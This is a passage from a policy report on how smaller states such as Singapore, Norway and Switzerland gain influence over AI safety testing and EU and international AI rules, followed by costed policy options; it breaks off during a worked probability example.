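The guidance leaves out much of what regulators worry about most, including attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a harmful task. It largely leaves out AI agents too, although the network plans to deal with them next. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so two governments could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

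American influence on the document is easier to trace than Singaporean influence. The network says its guidance builds "most notably" on a NIST publication about automated benchmarks, and it takes its three principles for designing a test from that publication. After CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, NIST (2026) said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and promised that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests. The country with the first detailed draft therefore had an advantage, as Britain did at ETSI. Singapore contributed a companion paper in July. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that institutes should test applications as well as the models they are built on, because applications are what people use. This would favour countries like Singapore, which have many such applications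 and no frontier models.

### The joint exercises

The network's members have also tested models together, mainly to see whether institutes in different countries can get comparable results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first trial on one of Meta's open-weight models in November 2024. Small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the scores, which is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to rely on results from abroad.

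Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025, on safety in different languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, such as crime and breaches of privacy. Both people and a language model judged the answers. The strength of the tested models' safeguards and the reliability of the automatic judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm. A safety score obtained in English may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other languages, and an automatic test may not reveal the difference.

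The third exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), an account by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Britain, Singapore and Japan as the leaders. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the part on cyber security. The participants focused on method because tests of agents were still too immature for the scores to be very informative about the models. An agent can score low because a tool is broken or it is allowed too few steps, as well as because it lacks a skill, so testers have to read the record of what it did.

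Singapore led or helped to lead all three exercises, which gave it more influence over methods than its budget would suggest. Its tool Moonshot was part of the multilingual work on agents. The network's guidance draws on its members' work and includes advice on comparable scoring that addresses problems that arose in the exercises. Singapore therefore probably influenced how the institutes test models, though its influence can't be separated from that of its partners.

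### Do shared tests lead to shared rules?

Critics can object that such toolkits make voluntary compliance look respectable without changing any rule. A company with bad results can still tell its customers that it completed a government-backed assessment, and a government that offers a free toolkit can point to it when people call for a law. British ministers used AISI similarly while they postponed their bill. The sample AI Verify report supports the objection, because even a model that fails a third of its checks gets a complete report.

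Supporters reply that governments must agree on how to measure a risk before agreeing on a limit. The World Internet Conference lists comparable safety evaluations first among five steps towards international coordination. Its report came from China, which is outside the network, so demand for shared tests extends beyond American allies.

The EU passed the AI Act before anyone had agreed on how to carry out the tests it requires, so a law can exist without shared testing methods. Shared methods matter more when regulators apply the law, because a duty to test means different things if each company chooses its own method. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations that measure what they claim to, hold up in real conditions and can be repeated by others. The network's guidance cites this requirement and explains how to meet parts of it. An evaluator in Singapore who followed the guidance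 could produce results that a company might use in Europe.

The objection is stronger for AI Verify, because after four years there is no documented case of a binding foreign rule incorporating it. The network's methods better support the reply, since the Code already has a place for them. They could influence enforcement if the AI Office began to judge companies' tests by the network's guidance, though it has not announced that it will.

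Thurnherr warns that institutes which share too much may end up with a research "monoculture", in which they all rely on the same approach and find it hard to change later. If ten institutes used the same flawed test, a dangerous model could pass all ten, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was. Singapore's work on languages helps guard against this by looking for failures that a test designed in English would miss.

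## Norway and Switzerland: two positions beside the European Union

Norway and Switzerland are not EU members, but both are much closer to EU lawmaking than Singapore, which has no formal part in it. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to three non-member countries and requires them to apply most EU market law. Swiss voters rejected joining the EEA in 1992, and Switzerland has instead negotiated access to the single market one sector at a time.

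Norway and Switzerland are both small, rich countries with good universities, so comparing them shows roughly how a state's relationship to the EU affects its influence when research strength is similar. The match is imperfect because Switzerland is probably stronger in AI, with two of Europe's leading technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. If influence over EU rules depended only on research, Switzerland should have more of it than Norway.

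### How an EU act enters Norwegian law

An EU act has no force in Norway when the EU adopts it. It first has to enter the EEA Agreement, which binds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein (the "EEA EFTA states"), in these steps:

1. Officials decide whether the act concerns the single market and is therefore "EEA-relevant".
2. The EU and the three states negotiate adaptation texts, which adjust the act to countries outside the EU's institutions.
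3. The EEA Joint Committee, where the three states speak with one voice, agrees with the EU to add the act to the Agreement.
4. If the act requires a change in national law, a state can make its consent conditional on its parliament's approval, under Article 103 of the Agreement.
5. Each state puts the act into effect at home.

Most of this work is routine. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) reports that it adopted 307 decisions covering 557 legal acts in eight meetings in 2024. At that rate, officials have to do the real bargaining before the meetings. The Committee decides by consensus, so Norway can refuse an act, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the EEA Agreement. Refusal is therefore a poor way to change one article of a long regulation.

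The AI Act has moved slowly through these steps. *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the responsible ministry's note on the Act. The Commission did not mark its 2021 proposal as EEA-relevant, but the member states marked their December 2022 version as such. In autumn 2023, a Norwegian government working group also concluded that the Act was EEA-relevant, shortly before the EU's institutions reached their final compromise that December. Norway had sent the Commission its views long before it settled whether the Act would bind it.

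According to the note, Norway must adopt the regulation unchanged except for the adaptation texts. Police cooperation, border control and foreign policy fall outside the Agreement, so the Act's provisions on law enforcement need separate treatment. The ministry also expects to need parliament's approval under Article 103, because the Act requires new laws, money and public bodies.

The hardest adaptation concerns general-purpose models. The Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, exclusive power to supervise their providers. The ministry regards this as a transfer of authority that needs an adaptation text, since Norway has not agreed to let EU bodies issue binding decisions to companies on its territory. There is a precedent for using the EEA's own supervisor, the EFTA Surveillance Authority. In financial services, it takes the binding decisions for companies in the three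 states, normally based on a draft from the EU authority, and the European Commission proposed the same arrangement for the EU's regulation on crypto-assets.

Under a similar arrangement for AI, the Surveillance Authority would sign the decisions, and the AI Office would make most of the technical judgements. This would matter little for frontier models, because their developers are based elsewhere and the Commission would deal with them directly. But Norway would make no decision of its own that its testers could inform.

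### Advice without a vote

Norway has its best chance to influence an EU act before there is a text. When the Commission drafts a proposal, the EEA Agreement requires it to seek informal advice from experts in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as it does from experts in the member states. The three governments can also send a joint position paper, called an EEA EFTA Comment.

The EEA EFTA States' *EEA EFTA Comment on Artificial Intelligence and Data Strategy* (2020) supported a risk-based approach to possible new AI rules ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission had already set out such an approach in a white paper in February 2020, and the comment explicitly agreed with it. The comment therefore gives no reason to think that the Commission would have chosen differently without it.

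Norway commented again once the proposal was out. Datatilsynet (2021), the Norwegian data protection authority, sent its input to a national position about two weeks after the ministry asked for it. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* records that the government published its position paper that year. By then the Commission was running a public consultation open to anyone, so Norway did not need its EEA membership to take part at this stage.

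The three states put some of their effort into protecting their own access, which EU member states don't have to do. In their 2020 comment, they asked the Commission to include them in all future work on the European data economy. In a more recent comment reported by EFTA, on an EU proposal to support industry, they stressed the integrity of the EEA Agreement alongside their points on the substance.

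After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council can change the text. Norway has no members in the Parliament and no minister in the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate and vote. Sloboda (2024) finds in *Law-Making in the EEA*, a legal study, that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can comment and propose amendments but are less able than member states to get them adopted.

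Norway probably loses less from having no vote in the Council than from having no seat in its working groups. The Council usually decides by a majority of states that represent at least 65% of the EU's population. If Norway joined, its 5.6 million people would make up a little over 1% of that population, so its vote would rarely be decisive. In the working groups, officials go through a proposal article by article, and one well-prepared delegate from a small country can get a definition changed.

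The bodies that apply the AI Act follow the same pattern. Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities. Norway can be at most an observer there until the Act enters the EEA Agreement. After that, its role will probably follow the model of the General Data Protection Regulation. When that regulation entered the Agreement in 2018, the adaptation text gave the data protection authorities of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein a place on the European Data Protection Board, where they can speak but not vote or serve as chair.

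Member states also sit on a committee that votes on the Commission's detailed rules under the Act. Europalov's *Kunstig intelligens, komiteen for (C129100)* lists Norway's digitalisation ministry as responsible for Norwegian participation. The page still describes the Act's EEA relevance as unsettled, which conflicts with the ministry's own note, so the listing is weak evidence that Norway has a settled place on the committee.

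Norway has a vote on European standards through its national member of CEN and CENELEC. But in June 2026 its standards body had trouble finding people to advise it. *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (Røise, 2026) reports that Standards Norway raised the alarm over a summer consultation that would help decide how Europe uses AI, while Norwegian technology circles stayed quiet. Norway lacked influence here despite its vote, which is of little use without specialists to read the draft and comment on it.

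### A Norwegian AI law that keeps moving

The government began preparing its own law without waiting for the Joint Committee. *Governance structure for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), by the public management agency DFØ, examined how Norway should enforce the Act and noted considerable uncertainty. The government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* later announced AI Norway (a national arena for responsible AI) and cooperation between the digitalisation, communications and data protection authorities. It also named the existing accreditation agency as the body responsible for accreditation under the Act.

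According to the law firm SVW's *Norway’s new AI Act*, Norway's digitalisation ministry published a draft law for consultation on 30 June 2025. It was due to take effect in late summer 2026. In August 2026, Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported a delay. Karianne Tung, then the minister responsible, hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, but said this depended on talks with the EU about adaptations and on the EU AI Act being added to the EEA Agreement.

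The EU had meanwhile amended its own law. *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and that Norway opened a consultation on them on 30 October. The consultation paper attributes the EU's postponement to late guidance and unfinished arrangements for national supervision, as well as the late standards. Norway thus had to revise its draft law because of changes on which it had no vote. Since the draft had not yet gone to parliament, Norway avoided passing a law and amending it a few months later.

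Digi.no reports that because of the delay, Norwegian companies do not yet have to comply with the EU's new requirement to label AI-generated content, except for systems used in the EU.

The gap has also left room for national action. Norway's parliament banned the creation and distribution of AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, according to RMF24's Polish report *Norwedzy mówią "dość" krzywdzącym treściom AI. Jest nowe prawo*. The MP behind the proposal argued that EU rules were coming too slowly and hoped that other countries would copy the ban. Anger at Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, prompted the ban, rather than a research programme. Still, the ban shows that an EEA state can legislate before the EU on a specific harm, at least while no EU act on the subject has entered the EEA Agreement.

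### Switzerland chooses a treaty and many small laws

Switzerland has no duty to adopt the AI Act, and its government, the Federal Council, decided in February 2025 not to copy it. The government chose instead to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law sector by sector. It would limit cross-sector rules to matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, and rely on voluntary industry measures for some of the rest.

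The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. It has 46 member states, including Norway, Switzerland and Britain, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. Governments must have a process for finding and reducing risks, let people challenge decisions that affect them, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the same duties or take different measures. The convention exempts national security.

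The convention contains no computing threshold, test procedure or fine, so a Swiss law based on it could be much less demanding than the AI Act. It would also contain few rules for frontier models, unless the government added some that the convention does not require. This suits a country without a leading developer, but the law would have few provisions that could use safety test results.

Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025. The Federal Council set the end of 2026 as its deadline for a draft law that would implement it and cover subjects including transparency, non-discrimination and supervision. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported in late October that the government was still relying on the convention, and that a stocktake would show where public authorities use AI and what risks this brings. The draft must still go to public consultation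 and then to parliament, and opponents can force a referendum on the law by collecting 50,000 signatures.

Voluntary measures are meant to take effect sooner than legislation. PCtipp's *Schweizer Massnahmen zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* describes a meeting where the government's digital advisory council discussed industry pledges, codes of ethics and standards, with the media and energy sectors as examples. Most participants supported these measures because legislation usually takes several years. Like the British reliance on voluntary testing, the measures may also make the legislation look less urgent.

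The sectoral approach lets officials write rules for banks or hospitals without first agreeing on a definition that applies to everyone. The drawback is that AI can complicate one bill after another. In June 2026, the Swiss parliament sent a media copyright bill back for review so that it would deal with AI, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026). Copyright had also slowed the broader British bill, so regulating by sector does not remove the dispute, though it may keep it from delaying other rules.

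### The limits that trade sets

Switzerland has the most freedom to set its own rules for AI used inside the country. For exports, much depends on its mutual recognition agreement with the EU, which has been in force since 2002 and covers 20 groups of products, such as machinery and medical devices. Where the agreement applies, a Swiss body can check that a product meets the requirements, and the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for a second check in the EU.

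The agreement works only while both sides treat their rules as equivalent and keep the agreement up to date. In May 2021 Switzerland ended talks on a broader treaty with the EU. The EU then declined to update the agreement's chapter on medical devices when its own rules changed. Swiss manufacturers lost their easier access to the EU market and had to appoint representatives there, although nobody had found their devices to be less safe.

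The AI Act raises the same problem, because AI used as a safety component in a regulated product can count as high-risk. The Act allows testing bodies from a non-EU country to carry out its assessments if that country has a suitable agreement with the EU, but the EU has to consent to one. Without such an agreement, a Swiss laboratory could be excellent at testing AI and still be unable to issue a certificate valid in the EU.

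In December 2024, negotiators agreed on a new package of treaties that would reduce this uncertainty. In return, Switzerland would regularly adopt EU rules in the areas covered, including product recognition, and the Commission would consult Swiss experts while drafting them. This is close to the Norwegian arrangement but covers only part of the market. The package needs approval from parliament and, almost certainly, from voters.

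### Research money and access to EU programmes

Neither country's best-known funding commitment has a separate amount for AI safety. In 2023 the Norwegian government promised at least NOK 1 billion (roughly £75 million) over five years for research on AI's effects on society, the technology itself and its use in business and public services. Two of the six research centres chosen in 2025 focus mainly on trustworthy or ethical AI. Assuming all six share the full sum equally, those two would get about £5 million a year between them. That figure would overstate spending on frontier safety, since trustworthy AI also includes privacy, explanations of decisions and energy use.

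In Switzerland, the federal technical universities and research institutes have put CHF 20 million of general AI funding into the Swiss AI Initiative over four years, or a little under £5 million a year, and given it a large amount of time on a national supercomputer. The initiative's main product is Apertus, an open language model. In *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*, Ibrahim (2025) expected improvements to Apertus to be among the main developments of 2026. The model has some value for safety research because its developers published the training data as well as the model, so researchers can study how a behaviour arose. But it is far less capable than a frontier model, so researchers can't use it to see what the most dangerous systems do.

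Both countries also pay into EU research programmes, but their positions here have differed more. Norway takes part in Horizon Europe, the main programme for 2021 to 2027, through the EEA Agreement. Its researchers can lead projects and receive EU grants on the same terms as those in member states. After the broader talks failed in 2021, the EU excluded Switzerland from full participation. Swiss researchers could still join many projects with Swiss funding, but they could not lead them, and they lost access to European Research Council grants. An agreement signed in November 2025 restored full participation, backdated to the start of that year.

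Switzerland was therefore outside for almost the whole period in which the EU negotiated the AI Act. The exclusion had nothing to do with the quality of its research, just as AISI did not lose early access to American models because its testing got worse. It is hard to say how much influence Switzerland lost, because joint projects mainly help researchers meet the people who later advise officials or sit on committees, and the effect of those contacts is seldom visible in a legal text.

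### The chair and the summit host

Switzerland has played a more visible role in international talks than in EU law. Thomas Schneider, a senior official at the Swiss communications office, chaired the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention. The treaty's flexible treatment of private companies later suited the Swiss approach. But other governments, including the American one, also wanted that flexibility, and a chair has to find wording that dozens of delegations can accept. Switzerland plausibly influenced the text through diplomacy. British research contributed more clearly to the Council's work on AI. The Alan Turing Institute prepared the proposal behind the Council's non-binding method for assessing AI's effects on human rights.

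Geneva will host the next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, in June 2027. A host can put subjects on the agenda and commission work that continues after the summit, as Britain did with the International AI Safety Report. Switzerland can do this without being an EU member, and its neutrality may help it bring American and Chinese officials together.

The Swiss government has so far set modest aims for such talks. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, welcomed international AI governance provided that it was "minimal". In November the Federal Council opposed a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).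 As host, Switzerland may still get agreement on testing methods or incident reports, but it is unlikely to press for binding limits.

### Is a hearing worth more than a free hand?

None of these episodes is a documented case of Norwegian or Swiss research changing an EU or international rule. Norway's comments on the AI Act come nearest for EU law, since they have dates, authors and a clear channel, but no change in the Act's text has been traced to them. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no influence occurred, because informal advice to the Commission is hard to trace and a Norwegian expert may have improved a sentence that nobody attributes to Norway. It does count against any claim that good universities and close ties to the EU are enough to produce visible influence. When Britain succeeded at ETSI, it also had a complete draft and a paid specialist to defend it.

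Norway's position is better than Switzerland's for a state that wants to change EU rules. EU officials ask Norway for its views when a proposal is easiest to change, and Norway can attend when authorities discuss how to apply a law. Swiss experts can submit the same evidence to a public consultation, but officials have no duty to ask them for it. Norway's advantage is modest because it shrinks once formal negotiations begin, and a country gains almost nothing from being asked early unless it brings specific evidence or wording.

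The Swiss position is better for a state that mainly wants suitable rules at home, especially for AI in public administration and local services. Switzerland can leave out parts of the AI Act that fit it badly and revise its law without negotiating with Brussels, but so far it has mostly used this freedom to wait. It has less freedom where companies export, and the new treaties would reduce it further for products.

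The difference between the two countries' positions matters least for frontier models. Norway would adopt the EU's rules, with the AI Office doing most of the supervision, while Switzerland is not preparing comparable rules under the convention. Both would depend on foreign authorities for information about an unreleased model. Their researchers would have no right to test one, despite Norway's opportunity to give its views in Brussels and Switzerland's freedom to write its own rules.

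## Policy options for a state outside a large regulatory bloc

Norway and Switzerland have good universities and money to spend, but neither has a right to test a frontier model. A government in a similar position has six main ways to get more influence from its research budget. The table gives rough estimates of their costs, based where possible on what Britain, Canada and Australia pay for similar work. It also gives the time from the first payment to the first change in a rule.

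| Option | Yearly cost | Legal or diplomatic precondition | Time to effect | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one field of testing | £4 million to £6 million | None for open-weight models; developers' consent for unreleased ones | 1 to 3 years | A larger institute takes over the field |
| Pay for standards editors and delegates | £100,000 to £200,000 per standard | Membership of the standards body | 1 to 2 years | The standard stays voluntary and few companies follow it |
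| Second staff to foreign regulators and drafting groups | About £200,000 per person | An invitation, and a host whose rules admit foreigners | 1 to 3 years | The host keeps the secondee away from the drafting |
| Pool testing with other middle powers | £2 million to £5 million per member | An agreement on secrecy and on who decides | 2 to 4 years | All members depend on one member's access and lose it together |
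| Make model access a condition of market entry | £5 million to £15 million, plus the cost of lost releases | A new law, and a market that developers want | 2 to 4 years | Developers stay away, or their home government retaliates |
| Align with a bloc's rules in return for a role in applying them | Officials' time and companies' compliance costs | A treaty with the bloc | 3 years or more | The state gets the duties without a meaningful role |

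### Specialists, editors and secondees

A small institute that tries to test everything will do most of it worse than AISI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers, states with some international influence that are not great powers, cannot match the United States or China at every level of AI and should not aim for self-sufficiency. The same reasoning applies to testing. Canada's whole institute costs about as much as the first option in the table, and so does Australia's if its money has to last four years. A government that spent that much on a single field could have one of the world's best teams in it.

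The field should be one that the large institutes neglect, that a rule-maker needs help with, and that does not depend on early access to models. Incident analysis is a good candidate. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined 382 provisions in places that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one of them. Every incident-reporting duty in their sample covers only what the reporting organisation itself controls. No body has the task of comparing the reports, so nobody would be responsible for noticing if the same fault appeared in several companies' models.

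A specialist institute could work out how to combine such reports if the regulators who receive them agreed to share them. If it succeeded, a larger institute might take up the subject with ten times the staff. That would be good for safety but would reduce the small state's influence, so the specialist institute should get its method into a standard or a regulator's guidance while it still leads.

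Funding standards editors is the cheapest way for such a state to influence standards. Britain paid no more than £120,000 for a year of drafting and promotion at ETSI. A state that copies this approach also needs a plan for getting the standard cited in laws, contracts or insurance policies, because its spending will achieve little if none of them ever refers to it.

A secondee costs more than an editor. AISI's published pay for technical staff below senior leadership goes up to £145,000. Assuming pension contributions, payroll taxes and travel add 40%, one person at the top salary costs about £203,000 a year. The main benefit is learning early what the drafters lack. For example, a secondee who hears in March that a working group cannot agree on when two models count as similar could ask colleagues at home to run the comparison by June. However, the host will expect the secondee to be independent,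 and a government that sends its secondee instructions will probably lose the post.

A state could also send testers to regulators outside Brussels. Only nine of the 144 governance bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified are dedicated AI regulators, and most of the others existed before they worked on AI. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and one experienced tester could make more difference there than in an office that already employs dozens.

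### Pooling tests with other middle powers

In April 2026, shortly after AISI had evaluated Mythos, Liz Kendall offered to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters, she said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, and that the cooperation should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) mentions that Britain and Canada had already agreed on a partnership between their institutes in June 2025. The think tank CEPA lists Germany among the countries that have since founded an institute. But Kendall's concrete promise was guidance on good testing practice, which is much easier to share than a laboratory.

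Others want closer cooperation. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports that some of these experts think Canada could lead it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund should back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth, to create shared capability that no single ally could afford. Although this proposal is for building AI, it would also give testers more open models to study.

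If five states each pooled £4 million a year, they would have £20 million, almost a third of AISI's annual budget. Companies would also benefit because they could deal with one group of testers. CEPA warns that competing national standards could subject companies to overlapping evaluations.

Pooling helps much less with access. If the members relied on AISI's arrangements with developers, a new American request like the one in September 2026 would shut them all out at once. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) distinguishes this "control gap" from a lack of capacity. If evaluators get their computing power and models from someone else, wider access can bring more people into testing while making them more dependent. A pool would be less exposed to such a cutoff if it owned some of its computing hardware and did much of its work on open-weight models.

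The members would also have to agree on which models to test, which is difficult because their laws use different criteria. South Korea's computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two conditions, on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model between the two thresholds would fall into the EU's strictest class but outside Korea's.

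*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes what a pool could eventually become. It proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, which would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes. The agency would start with joint evaluations and later monitor whether countries complied with agreed safeguards. A linked agreement would let only compliant countries import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield expected this to take years or decades. Middle powers could not set it up alone, because it depends on the United States, whose export controls on chips would be the starting point.

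### A shared institute for African states

Most African states have no AI safety body of their own to contribute to a joint effort. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Their plan consists of an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, an annual forum under the African Union, public education about AI, and policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first.

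The strongest reason for an African state to set up its own institute is that foreign institutes seldom test for some of the harms African governments worry about. Segun and colleagues describe altered audio clips during Kenya's 2022 election and deepfakes that worsened ethnic conflict in Ethiopia. A state that joined a British-led pool instead might get excellent tests for cyber-attacks but none for false election claims in Hausa.

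*UK Backs New AI Projects in Africa*, a news report from October 2025, describes plans for an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town, as part of a British and Canadian programme. The hub would train researchers and policymakers and build tools that detect risks in several African languages. But a foreign programme can end when the government behind it changes its priorities. The credits and cloud services that companies offer to researchers, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* discusses, can also end when the companies' priorities change.

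Even small contributions from African governments would make a shared institute more secure. Twenty states paying £200,000 each a year would raise £4 million, about the same as the annual budget of Australia's institute. The institute would also need somebody to act on its findings. A Kenyan bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, who could become the first regular user of the institute's work.

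### The G20 in 2027

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. He hopes to conclude it at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, hence the name "Manchester Compact" in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

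The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is considering a firmer agreement than Burnham's compact. Alongside its November report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, whereas a compact may be only a joint statement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico article, reports that few people know what form the compact will take. A senior figure familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a coalition of the willing.

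The main obstacle is American policy. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. A day later, all of them endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". These non-binding guidelines call for governments to regulate sector by sector and avoid new AI regulators, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Britain therefore endorsed this advice shortly before one of its own parliamentary committees asked for a new AI regulator. President Trump has also dismissed international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

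The principles do leave room for technical work. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* reports that they allow new rules where existing ones cannot deal with a technology, and that members supported the open development of standards. The technical standards AISI is due to propose fit this wording much better than a new international agency would.

A convention would also take a long time. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and in February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked when Britain would ratify it, according to Westminster Brief. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the Manchester summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

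In 2027, another small state could offer a finished test procedure or a definition of a reportable incident to whichever group forms, but it would have to do so early. None of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention was African, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only after the text was final.

### Access as a condition of market entry

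Australia's government and the British committee both want to replace voluntary access with a legal duty, which would be new almost everywhere. Schwab and colleagues found an AI safety institute or similar body in 11 of their 20 jurisdictions, but none of these bodies had enforcement powers. They conclude that none of these jurisdictions outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, although South Korea's law comes closest. For Britain, Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development according to broad principles.

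The state has to pay for a regulator and testers, but it may lose more if companies decide not to release their models there. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, adds that a developer annoyed by a foreign rule can quickly get the American government on its side. He believes laws with effects abroad worked best when technical officials could negotiate them without much political attention, and that AI has become too important for that. His main example is the EU, so the objection is even stronger for a country with a fraction of the EU's market.

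A state can influence AI companies more quickly and cheaply through their customers. Financial regulators in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Britain and Israel have issued AI guidance that creates no new statutory duty, but banks tend to follow it because the same regulators supervise them. These four documents contain 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as enforceable soft law. A supervisor could similarly tell banks to buy models only from developers that accept independent tests. This might take months instead of years, but it would cover only the models that banks buy, and usually only after their release.

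### Alignment with the EU, with or without its law

The most detailed plan for closer EU-UK cooperation is Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* (2024). It recommends four steps:

- invest together in supercomputers through EuroHPC, the EU's joint programme, which Britain joined in May 2024;
- bring AI standards closer together, with BSI working alongside the European bodies;
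- link AISI with the EU's AI Office, so that they can divide up testing and do research together;
- reform the EU-US Trade and Technology Council and let Britain join.

The link between AISI and the AI Office is the most promising part, because AISI had twice the AI Office's budget at the time, while the AI Office was about to receive legal powers over developers, which AISI lacked. The Tony Blair Institute considered the existing trade agreement between Britain and the EU flexible enough for formal cooperation. It also expected difficulties, since the EU uses standards to apply its laws while Britain mostly treats them as voluntary, and Brexit had made officials on both sides less willing to work together. The institute warned that a change of administration in Washington might reduce support for forums like the trade council. The administration changed six months later, so that proposal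 looks less promising now.

Under this plan, Britain would not have to adopt the AI Act, so the EU would have little reason to give it a formal role in applying the Act. A state that wants such a role would probably need an arrangement closer to Norway's.

Aligning with EU rules adds less protection if the Brussels effect already works for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument against this, that companies can give full safety documentation only to European customers, and one for it, that the Code of Practice requires safety measures in the model itself. If the second argument is right, an outside state already gets most of the protection without aligning, and would mainly gain a formal role by doing so.

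### The case for spending at home

All six options assume that influence abroad is worth paying for. Leicht thinks that middle powers should stop trying to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI and prepare for its effects instead. He expects criminals to target rich countries that have been slow to build defences, and fears that these countries could also lose jobs and income to American AI companies whose profits they can't tax. He wants them to invest in protection against misuse, technology that helps defenders, and a national economic strategy. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues for safe and practical uses of AI at home over a race with the superpowers.

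Domestic protection has the great advantage of not needing anyone else's consent. A hospital that repairs its software is safer whatever the US government or the EU decides. The need for such protection is also growing. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Most middle powers already take a similar approach to regulation. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of these countries' provisions concern how people use AI.

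But a country cannot deal with every danger at the point of use. A model's ability to produce sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety tuning, and the images may appear anywhere. National defences would also work poorly against a system that its own developer could no longer control. Leicht himself calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code a very effective way of putting the law into practice, but he doubts that the EU would enforce it against American opposition. A reader who expects the EU to stand firm therefore has good reason to reject his conclusion.

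One team of testers can also serve both aims, so a state need not choose strictly between them. A British regulator was the first to use AISI's results on Mythos. A cautious government could fund only tests that would be worth having even if nobody abroad read them, and then spend a fairly small amount more on editors and secondees.

### An invented example: two ways to spend £20 million

Suppose a government wants its research to end in a lasting rule. It estimates the chance of getting access to the necessary models at 0.5, of usable findings at 0.9, of uptake at 0.3, and of the rule's political survival at 0.6. Each figure assumes that the previous step has succeeded. The chance that a project gets all the way through is

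0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.081, or 8.1%.

Perfect research would raise the figure for findings to 1.0 and the result to 9%. If uptake rose to 0.5 instead, the result would be 13.5%. The government compares two plans using the yearly costs given above, £203,000 per specialist and £120,000 per editor.

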